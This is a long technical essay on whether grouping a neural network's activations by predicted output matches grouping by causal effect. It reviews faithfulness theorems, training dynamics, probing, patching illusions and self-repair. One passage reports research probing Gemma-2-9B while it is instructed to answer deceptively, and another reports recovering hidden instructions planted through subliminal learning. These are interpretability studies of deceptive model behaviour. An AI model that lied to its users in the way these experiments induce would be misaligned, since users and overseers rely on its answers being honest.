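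The proof works for any distribution of parameter values that has a density, even one sharply peaked at the balance, although Andersen says it assumes that all values are equally probable. The proof fails only if some process produces exact balance with positive probability. If better-matched slugs merely survive more often, that probability is still zero, but near balance becomes very common. Andersen argues that this is just as bad, because imperfect measurements can make nearly balanced causes look perfectly balanced.

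Weinberger replies by asking what it means to give a parameter a probability when a parameter is a fixed feature of a population. He proposes treating the parameter as depending on a further variable and adding that variable to the model. In the road example, the added variable is the decision that set both the road budget and the police budget. The larger model is faithful as long as some values of the added variable would not have produced cancellation. When a cancellation is a genuine coincidence, he prefers models that don't need it, on grounds of explanation and prediction, without claiming that coincidences are improbable.

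A neural network's initial weights come from a random number generator, and training then changes them all together. A larger causal model would include the random seed, the data and the training procedure as variables. But that model is of limited help to someone studying one finished network, because those variables are now fixed. If training has balanced two paths in that network, every recording of it will show the balance.

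### Volume in which space?

Meek's theorem and the coarsening theorem use volume in the space of probability distributions, where deterministic networks are isolated points, but a developer draws weights at random. A set of distributions can have zero volume even if every choice of weights produces a distribution in that set. In a square, for example, the points whose two coordinates are equal have zero area, but if both coordinates are copies of one number w, every value of w gives such a point.

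Almost every model in the space of distributions is faithful. But a deterministic network with a chain from input to activation to output is unfaithful at every setting of its weights, because the input determines the activation.

Boeken and colleagues' proof for restricted families of models requires the family to contain at least one faithful member, because otherwise the relevant function could be zero everywhere. The family of deterministic networks has no such member, so the proof does not apply to it. We need a theorem about weights to learn whether ties are rare in networks.

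### The case for generic weights

A transformer predicts the next token from the vector it computes at the last position of the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that for almost all weights, different prompts give different vectors, and that training doesn't change this.

For two different prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights if every component of the network is real-analytic. Such a function has zeros of measure zero unless it is zero everywhere, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last vectors. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the network can pass along just the last token's embedding plus its position's embedding. Otherwise, an attention head can copy from the first position where they differ. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only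 finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same last vector still has measure zero.

Training needs a separate argument, because it might carry ordinary starting weights into the exceptional set. A step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ by

θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss and η the step size. This map could squash a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it locally stretches volume, is zero. The determinant is also a real-analytic function, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere. So if the weights have a density before the step, they have one after it. The same holds after any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, however one chooses the batches of data.

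The theorem thus proves that parameters trained this way come from a distribution with a density, which critics of faithfulness say one can't assume about nature. It applies to gradient descent, whereas most developers of large language models use adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and other text through six language models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last vectors. They counted two vectors within 0.000001 of each other as a collision, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model and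 no collisions.

The guarantee can fail in several ways. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Equal position embeddings can have the same effect if the other weights hide the remaining differences. The proof doesn't cover activation functions that aren't smooth, such as the ReLU. It also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds weights to a small set of values to save memory, because a finite grid of weights has measure zero. The only evidence for quantized models is experimental. With weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, three models still showed no collisions, and the smallest distances in their final layers were larger than at full precision.

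The construction also relies on an embedding for each absolute position, but many current models encode only the distance between tokens. If such a model reads the prompts "a" and "a a" with no start marker, attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors in both cases. The last token's vector is therefore the same for both prompts at every layer, whatever the weights. A start marker, which many of these models use, removes this collision.

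### What distinct states do to the partitions

If every prompt produces its own activation, every fibre contains a single prompt, and P(T | i) is the model's output on that prompt. Deterministic networks fell outside the coarsening theorem because of the extreme lack of overlap between activations and bypass states. This lack of overlap is generic for whole states.

Two prompts with different last vectors could still get the same output probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch a proof that this almost never happens. The function from weights to output probabilities is also real-analytic, so they again need only one setting of the weights that gives two given prompts different output probabilities. They start from weights that give the prompts different last vectors after normalisation. They use the first vector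 as the output weights for one token and the second as those for another, and set all other output weights to zero. Normalised vectors have about the same length, so each has a larger dot product with itself than with the other, and the two prompts get different top tokens.

This result implies that if the target is a sampled token and the component is the whole last-position state, almost every network puts each prompt in its own observational class. As with the Auxiliary Theorem, the conclusion holds for generic weights because they leave no prompts grouped together, but without such groups it isn't useful.

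Things that are distinct in principle can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Hu and colleagues tried to recover a hidden instruction, such as one to love cats, from number sequences that a model had written under its influence. In theory, the original instruction fits an unlimited supply of such data better than any other. But seven of the text-search methods they tried each failed in all 20 attempts to find an instruction that named the animal. Their own method found one in 18 of 20 attempts, though the instructions it found fitted the data slightly less well than the original.

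However, the theorem as stated doesn't apply to smaller components, where different inputs can produce identical activations whatever the weights. A transformer that writes text from left to right computes the activation at each position from the tokens up to that point, so "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank flooded in March" produce the same activation at "bank". The squared distance between the two activations is zero for all weights, which is the possibility that the proof has to exclude. The fibre of that activation contains every text that begins with "The bank", and P(T | i) is an average over all of them.

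If a single neuron at the last position is smooth, and some setting of the weights gives it different values for two prompts, then almost every setting does. In exact arithmetic, such a neuron would have a different value for every prompt. But a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so among 100,000 prompts many must share one. Finite precision hardly matters for a vector of 4,096 such numbers, because it has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values.

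### The case for special weights

Some sets of measure zero attract the weights during training, which doesn't move through weight space at random. For example, two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. A smooth neuron without a bias whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero typically receives no gradient and stays at zero. Once the weights are in such a set, training can't move them out, and random variation between batches can pull weights outside the set closer to it.

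For example, let w be the distance of the weights from such a set, and suppose that each batch multiplies w by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average distance grows. But a typical run has about equal numbers of the two multipliers, and each pair multiplies w by 0.9. After 200 steps, w in a typical run has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its original value, while the average still grows because w becomes enormous in a few rare runs. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study this effect in *Stochastic Collapse* and find that gradient noise can draw networks towards simpler subnetworks with vanishing or redundant neurons, even where descending the average loss would lead away from them.

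Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can have a similar result. Suppose the network uses two weights u and v only through their product, and the data favour a product of c. Training minimises

½(uv − c)² + ½λ(u² + v²),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when u and v are equal in size, and it then comes to λ|uv|. The best product is exactly zero whenever c lies between −λ and λ. A whole range of data thus has its optimum on a set of measure zero. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, treats such cases generally and shows how some symmetries of a network lead to zero weights and others to matrices of low rank.

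Special weights of this sort mostly help the coarsening theorem hold. If the matrix applied to an activation maps a direction to zero, activations that differ only in that direction have the same effect in every context, so they can't produce a violation. Redundant neurons are less benign, because patching one of a pair leaves the other unchanged and produces a combination that never occurs naturally.

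Developers also impose exact equalities deliberately. *Pruning* sets small weights to zero, and *weight tying* uses the same weights in two places. One can repeat the real-analytic argument in the smaller space of weights that remain free, but only after finding a separating example that satisfies the constraint. Many models, for example, use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the last vector into token scores. The construction by Hu and colleagues sets the matrix that produces the scores freely, so it doesn't carry over to these models unchanged.

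### How training can create a violation

The most worrying pressure towards exceptions comes from the training objective. A network is trained to give the right answer on ordinary inputs, and many inputs have the same right answer, so its predictions for them move closer together. The objective has no term for patched runs, so patching in the activations from those inputs can still have very different effects.

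A network with two weights, u and v, illustrates the whole process. It has two equally likely inputs. The activation a and the bypass b are both 0 on the first input and both 1 on the second. The output is ua − vb, and the correct output is 0 on both inputs. The network is always correct on the first input, so only the second affects training, and the loss is ½(u − v)².

With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference u − v by 0.9 and does not change the sum u + v. Suppose training starts at u = 1.2 and v = 0.4.

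| | At the start | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1.2 | 0.8 (nearly) |
| v | 0.4 | 0.8 (nearly) |
| Difference between the outputs on observing a = 1 and a = 0 | 0.8 | 0.0000000006 |
| Difference between the mean outputs on imposing a = 1 and a = 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The violation would be exact at u = v, a line with no area in the plane of weights. Training never reaches the line from this start, so the measure-zero argument is correct. It is also useless to a researcher, who will see two activations with the same prediction and assign them the same effect. (A step size of exactly 0.5 would reach the line in one step from any starting point. This is the squashing of volume that Nikolaou and colleagues have to exclude for transformers.)

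Ordinary weight decay would gradually shrink both weights and the violation towards zero, because the task requires neither path. A third input with a = 2, b = 0 and a correct output of 1.6 can prevent this by keeping u near 0.8. With a decay strength of 0.001, v then settles slightly below u, and the two predictions differ by about 0.0008 while the effects still differ by about 0.8. The decay therefore keeps the network a small, fixed distance from the exact violation.

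The process resembles Andersen's sea slugs more than a random draw. Selection acts on the result in normal conditions, so two paths end up matched because matching improves the result. No experiment described so far measures how often large networks contain such matched paths, and the example was built to have one. But training does push towards equal predictions, and Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) documented a strong form of this in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. When an image classifier continues training after it classifies all its training images correctly, the last-layer activations for each class draw together around a single point. All the images of a class then have nearly the same output, so any earlier component with a bypass has large groups of activations with nearly tied predictions.

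Quantization can turn a near-violation into an exact one. Once u and v differ by less than a billionth, rounding them to 8 or 4 bits almost certainly gives them the same value. The collision tests on rounded models don't rule this out, because they checked whether different prompts have different states. In the two-weight network, the activations 0 and 1 are still distinct after rounding, but they give the same prediction.

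### How much volume lies near a violation?

The region within a small distance of a surface has volume, even though the surface itself has none. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated the size of that region for linear models with Gaussian noise. They call a model *λ-strong-faithful* if every correlation that the graph allows to be non-zero is larger than λ in absolute value. This includes correlations that remain after holding other variables fixed. Reliably detecting a correlation of size λ takes roughly 1/λ² observations, so λ = 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 observations.

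Three variables with an arrow between each pair give six surfaces on which some correlation is zero. Adding variables creates more surfaces and makes them curve more, so a thin layer around them fills more of the space. Uhler and colleagues drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1 in random graphs of ten variables, each linked to two others on average. About 90% of the models failed the condition at λ = 0.01. About 70% still failed at λ = 0.001, which would take around a million observations.

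The shape of the graph matters a great deal. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the share of models that fail, and for ten variables and λ = 0.01 their formulas give these values:

| Shape of the graph | Share of models that fail, at least |
|---|---|
| Tree (one route between any two variables) | 9% |
| Single loop (two routes) | 37% |
| Two end variables joined by eight parallel routes | 99.99% |

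Making every arrow strong helps in trees, where a correlation is small only if some arrow along the route is weak. It hardly helps when there are parallel routes, because strong effects can cancel each other just as weak ones can. A layer of a neural network has many units side by side between input and output, so it looks much more like the last row than the first.

These figures don't transfer directly to networks, which are neither linear nor noisy in this way. They also count a model as failing if even one correlation of this kind is small, and ten variables have up to 11,520 of them. In the graph with parallel routes, the bound comes from 1,032 surfaces, each accounting for only about 1% of the volume. Someone interested in a single pair of variables would rarely encounter a small value.

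But a researcher who wants an observational partition is interested in all the pairs. Ten thousand activations form about 50 million pairs. Suppose the activations' predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the researcher groups the activations into 20 classes of equal width. Each class has 500 members, and about 2.5 million pairs consist of two members of the same class. With generic weights and a smooth output, none of these pairs is an exact tie, so the theorem covers none of them. Narrower classes contain fewer such pairs but also save fewer experiments.

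## What have experiments found when activation statistics are compared with interventions?

Researchers could use existing tools to test the coarsening theorem inside a trained network. They would record a component's activations and the network's outputs, group the activations that predict the same output, and patch several activations from each group into the same random inputs. If two activations from the same group had different effects, that would be a violation.

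None of the experiments below runs this test. Most of them compare a probe for a human label with an intervention on one direction or a few features, so they measure neither partition exactly. They also report averages, such as probe accuracy, which don't show whether any two activations tie. They still find some distinctions in the data that have no causal effect, and some causal differences that don't appear in the data. The second kind of mismatch is much worse, because it gives a researcher who relies on observational classes a wrong answer, while the first only wastes some experiments.

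### Information that the network doesn't use

Probes often recover more information from activations than the network seems to need. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* to test whether this extra information affects the model's behavior. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher trains a probe to find the directions that carry a property, projects each activation onto the space orthogonal to them, and checks whether the model behaves differently. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Decodability is Not Causality*, where they say that how well a probe recovers a property need not reflect how much the task depends on it.

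A probe can also succeed by memorising words, for example by learning which ones are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes *control tasks*, which guard against this by giving each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones means little.

Amnesic probing only loosely resembles a test of the theorem. It removes a property by setting one part of every activation to the same value. This can show whether the model's behaviour depends on the property at all, but it doesn't compare the effects of two activations that the network produces without intervention. Barez and colleagues add that the removal can be imperfect, which makes any change in behaviour harder to interpret.

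Huang and Chang (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each as a token, to count between one and ten black shapes. The network answered every training and test image correctly, so the true count is also its output on these images. A probe for the count therefore estimates P(T | i), the quantity that defines the observational partition.

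By the final layers, a linear probe could predict the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from another image no longer changed the network's answer. The network collects its answer in a separate summary token. A probe on that token also exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle layers, although patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. In both cases, activations that predicted different counts had the same effect on the images tested, as the theorem allows.

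Object patches in the middle layers showed the opposite mismatch. The probe recovered the count poorly there, but moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the number of visible objects stayed the same.

This experiment can't show a violation, because each of the 20 image pairs that Huang and Chang checked had two different counts. If the activation they patched in and the one it replaced each occur only with their own image's count, the two belong to different observational classes, even if a linear probe separates them poorly. A violation would require two activations from images with the *same* count that give different answers when patched into the same third image.

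Some further examples fit the theorem. In some middle layers, patching a rectangle's activation from either a three-object or a four-object image into an image with only the rectangle changed the answer from 1 to 2. The two activations had the same effect even though they ordinarily go with different answers.

### When the best predictor has no effect

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) fits probes and runs interventions on the same activations, and explains why the two can disagree. The first network it studies is a four-layer transformer trained on sequences of three symbols. A process with three hidden states produces the symbols, so the best predictor has to track a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Because the belief determines the correct prediction for the next symbol, a probe for the belief is close to a probe for the network's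 own output.

The experiments compare three ways of finding the directions that carry the belief. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by the results of interventions, without using prediction error. The second network is Llama-2-7B, where the target is a named person's birth year and the intervention should change the decade the model gives. The steering errors in the two networks are on different scales.

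| Network | Method | Prediction error | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The OLS probes predict best and steer worst. In Llama, steering with the OLS direction leaves the same error as doing nothing.

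The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations (one of the uncorrelated directions in which they vary), the weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty, which is zero for OLS. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another has variance 0.00000001 and covariance 0.000001. OLS gives them weights of 0.5 and 100, so the second direction dominates the probe although it hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.001, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.001.

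In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation is about 10⁻⁹, which is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number near 1, so the probe may be picking up rounding errors. Emneby and colleagues do not identify the source of the covariance, but it isn't sampling error, because they used every sequence of up to eight symbols.

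Testing on new data doesn't always expose such a probe. In Llama, the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, so a careful researcher would have seen a warning sign. In the small transformer, the OLS probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but steering with it had no effect.

These results don't contradict the theorem. In the small transformer, Emneby and colleagues used the activation just before the output. Nothing bypasses the whole vector there, so its two partitions are identical. Changing only the probe's plane turns the rest of the vector into a bypass. A researcher who grouped whole activations by predicted output and patched whole activations would still find the right effects, but would be wrong to assume that the directions that predict the output are the ones that produce it.

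The Llama experiment matches the theorem's setting less closely because its target is the person's true birth year rather than the model's answer. The ridge probe's success also depended partly on interventions, because Emneby and colleagues used them to choose the penalty.

### Which features change the answer?

Tiwari and colleagues examine which parts of a probe for whether a statement is true matter when Gemma-2-9B is instructed to answer deceptively. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at one layer into features. They rank these features first by alignment with the probe, and then by how strongly small changes in them affect the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings have 22 in common, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance.

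Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 reversed it on 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed about 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%.

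Part of this gap follows from the design, because the shared features had to score well on a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny intervention. The probe-only features are more informative, because removing them shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared features did but changed far fewer answers.

Tiwari and colleagues partly closed the gap without using the model's responses, by selecting features based on both their alignment with the probe and how active they were in the data. Removing 16 features chosen this way reversed 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe reversed 6.1%. A researcher who looks only at a probe's weights can therefore miss causal information that the recorded activations contain.

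The study doesn't estimate the observational partition, because the probe's labels record whether each statement is true rather than what the model outputs. The model was instructed to lie and gave the factually correct answer on 40% of statements, so the labels and outputs often disagreed.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds that the relation between probe results and intervention results can differ between two models. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a direction that identified the task perfectly was also effective. In BAGEL, the corresponding direction identified the task with 73% accuracy, but intervening on it or on a larger subspace did not produce the intended selective effect. Probes on the full activation were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models, even though Chameleon's layers differed in their causal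 roles.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Probes are trained to predict a chosen target, but researchers often look for structure in the activations alone, by clustering them or training a sparse autoencoder. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that these methods tend to find "features of the activations", which describe how the activations are distributed, and can miss "features of the model", which the network's computations use.

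In one of the post's examples, a layer of ten ReLU neurons helps compute x², and the next step uses only the direction in the ten-dimensional space that gives x². Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders analyze all ten dimensions, and nothing in either method favors that direction. In a real network, thousands of such calculations could overlap in one layer, each producing structure that later layers don't use.

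In another example, the objects are red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers might use colour and shape separately, but a sparse autoencoder would tend to learn one feature for each of the four combinations, because then only one feature is active at a time. The activations alone aren't enough to determine which description matches the computation.

In the comments, one reader tried the x² example and found that the second principal component came fairly close to x² but didn't explain the network well. Another pointed out that a principal component analysis of the gradients recovers the right direction exactly. The post had already suggested using gradients because they contain information about later computation. A third reader thought the criticisms were good but too weak to justify the title, because a layer's activations contain all the information required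 for the model's prediction and are still a sensible place to start.

The argument applies more strongly to sparse autoencoders than to the observational partition, which groups activations by the output that follows. In the x² example, nothing bypasses the layer. If the fit is exact, the activations for x = 3 and x = −3 give the same output and have the same effect, so the observational and causal partitions both group them together. Principal component analysis doesn't use the outputs. In the coloured shapes example, if all four kinds of object lead to different outputs, both partitions have four cells whether the network processes colour and shape separately or processes each combination as a unit, so neither partition can distinguish these two cases.

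*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the concern raised in the post. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, and they scored the explanation by whether a model could use it to recognise the tokens where the feature was active. In many settings, especially in larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. A control that gave each token new random noise every time it appeared scored near chance.

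The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects learned computation. The theorem concerns a different question, since a random network also has a causal partition and its features may well affect its output, even though that output is useless.

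The variance a feature explains is also an unreliable guide to its effect on the output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output, but the easy feature explained much more of the variance in the layer before the output.

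Lampinen and colleagues plotted one network's activations along the first two principal components. The points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, while the hard feature was barely visible. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features but didn't close it. Similar biases appeared in image networks and transformers, although some combinations of task, architecture and training method weakened or reversed them.

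Sorting these activations into the two visible clusters would group together activations with different effects on the hard output. A predictor of both outputs would separate them, so this isn't a violation in the theorem's sense, but it is a practical danger for anyone who clusters activations by distance. Choosing directions by their variance is no safer. In Emneby and colleagues' Llama data, the strongest principal component had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge probe's direction, yet the probe gave that component little weight.

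### Dormant directions

The most disputed evidence about hidden causal differences concerns patches to a single direction. In such a patch, the researcher changes an activation's coordinate along one vector v to match the coordinate from another run, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

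Makelov and colleagues give a small example with three hidden units. An input x gives the units the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies but has no connection to the output, so they call it *causally disconnected*. The second unit is *dormant* because it is always 0, although changing it would affect the output.

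A run with x = 1 has hidden values (1, 0, 1). We can patch it from a run with x = 5 along the direction that points equally along the first two units. The patch has to raise the sum of those two units from 1 to 5, and it splits the increase evenly, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the patch had transferred x, but the third unit hasn't changed. The difference between the runs along this direction comes from the disconnected first unit, and the patch changes the output through the dormant second unit.

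Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a store, John hands some milk to somebody, and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the names, and patched between sentences that differed only in that order. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name and the share of answers that changed. A reduction of more than 100% usually means that the preference reversed.

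| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

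Patching one direction in the feedforward layer has a larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that can't influence the output is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all its effect after the same removal. The feedforward result was stronger for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a direction fitted to one pair of facts could change the recalled fact, but patching the whole layer had a negligible effect.

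They expect the pattern to be common. Suppose one component writes a signal, a later one reads it, and a feedforward layer between them plays no part in the task. The layer's neurons still vary with the signal because the layer receives it. The layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so some dormant combination of neurons can write the signal back out. Adding that combination to one that varies with the signal gives a direction that has the intended effect when patched.

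### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion", because a researcher could conclude that the model stores the information in a place where it doesn't use it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues note that GPT-2 does the naming task with 91.6% accuracy, so they read a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also object to the preference measure because it can fall by about 50% without the answer changing, as when a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the factual recall experiment, they think that a direction fitted to a single pair of facts is likely to overfit, and that showing it returns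 the other fact's answer explains little about the model. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

The other part concerns the test for an illusion, which removes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues apply it to the third unit of the small example, which is clearly the right place to patch. A change to that unit can be split into a part that doesn't affect the output and a part that does. Patching along only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

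This counterexample doesn't show that the test fails in GPT-2, where a feedforward layer affects the output in many directions. In the small network, the output depends on only one direction in the space of hidden units. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov's code first rescales each part to length 1, and they expect rescaling to make the correct direction look even worse, but it makes that direction look better. Patching along a vector of length 1 in the direction that affects the output sets the output to the source's value, 5, so the correct and misleading directions both keep their full effect. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40%, which is more than the correct one keeps, so the test can't identify the right direction in this network either way.

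Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that natural activations cover only part of the space, and that there is no reason for that part to be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. They consider the results a fact about distributed representations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda anticipate a similar doubt in the longer version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They think there is reason enough to distrust a direction as an explanation if patching along the part of it that can affect the output destroys the effect.

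By Makelov and colleagues' definition, a subspace is dormant if patching in values from ordinary runs almost never affects the model's output, while some other value would affect it a great deal. The values with large effects are therefore ones that ordinary data don't produce. Because the theorem compares only states that occur, a dormant subspace doesn't violate it, whoever is right about the word. The case resembles the steering problem that Guo and colleagues describe, where observations don't determine the effect of an activation outside the observed range.

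The whole-layer patch is closer to what the theorem covers, because it inserts a complete activation from an ordinary run. The feedforward layer encodes the order of the names, but replacing its whole activation hardly affects the answer, which does not conflict with the theorem.

### Components that compensate

A network can also respond to a patch in ways that never appear in undisturbed runs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured in two ways how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model mattered when the model completed factual statements. The *direct effect* is how much a layer's own output raises the score of the model's chosen token, which they could calculate from an undisturbed run and the weights. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

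McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect on a language model's output score with the total effect of replacing that layer's output. The total effect should usually be at least as large, since the replacement can also disrupt later layers that depend on that output. In most layers it was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except near the end of the network. In the examples the paper examines closely, replacing one attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more, and some feedforward layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less. Training with dropout could produce this kind of compensation, but the developers trained this model without it.

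*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and general text. It defines *self-repair* as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the head's output was replaced.

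Some of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the vector, so replacing it makes the vector shorter, and dividing by the smaller number S′ raises the scores that remain. The change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

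If the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in length therefore offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Small sets of neurons also contribute, because they normally cancel some of the head's output and stop when that output is removed.

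Compensation makes recordings poor predictors of an effect's size, but it doesn't by itself create violations. If later layers compensate for differences between two activations, the activations' effects become more alike. This tends to merge classes in the causal partition, which the theorem allows.

Cancellation also occurs in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to add a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent early in training, appeared by 21% of the way through, and then grew stronger.

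This could have been the kind of balance found in the two-weight network, which patching breaks. Patrawala and colleagues therefore tested whether the second layer responds to the first or both follow the same input. They scaled the contribution the second layer received from the first, from zero to twice its normal size. The second layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to that contribution, and in some layers it turned into reinforcement when the contribution was removed.

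The second layer thus counteracts the first layer's contribution, and it would counteract a patched contribution too. In some directions this response was about as large as the change itself, so almost none of the change remained after the second layer. The observational and interventional results agree here, at least on the direction of the response. The experiment doesn't rule out dangerous matched paths elsewhere in the network, and it measures the next layer's response instead of the model's answer.

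Backup components could still cause a violation, as the two sufficient bits did in the earlier example. A head may supply the answer on some prompts, while on others a backup supplies the same answer and the head's output makes no difference. The head's activations from both sets of prompts would predict that answer equally well, but only activations from the first set would produce it when inserted into runs on other prompts.

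Rushing and Nanda came close to testing this, because they took both their prompts and their replacement activations from general text, as the definition of do(i) requires. But they averaged over the replacements to measure how much each head matters, which hides any differences between activations that predict the same answer.

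## How can causal macro-variables still be learned from activations?

Patching every saved activation into many random inputs would reveal such differences, but the theorem was meant to avoid that work. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt based a procedure called *causal feature learning* on the theorem. A researcher can adapt the procedure to a network, although some of the adaptations bring back part of the work.

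### Causal feature learning

Chalupka demonstrates the procedure on simulated data about wallpaper. The micro-variable is the hue of a room's walls, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, and the outcome is the electrical conductance of a person's skin. A hidden variable affects both. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of the outcome for each observed state. Here a neural network learns how skin conductance varies with hue.
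2. Group the states with similar predictions. The hues fall into four classes, each a quarter of the colour circle, in which the probability of high conductance is 1, 1/3, 0 and 4/5.
3. Pick one state from each class and impose it. Chalupka uses hues of 36, 100, 195 and 320 degrees, and high conductance follows in 22, 1, 6 and 23 out of 25 trials.
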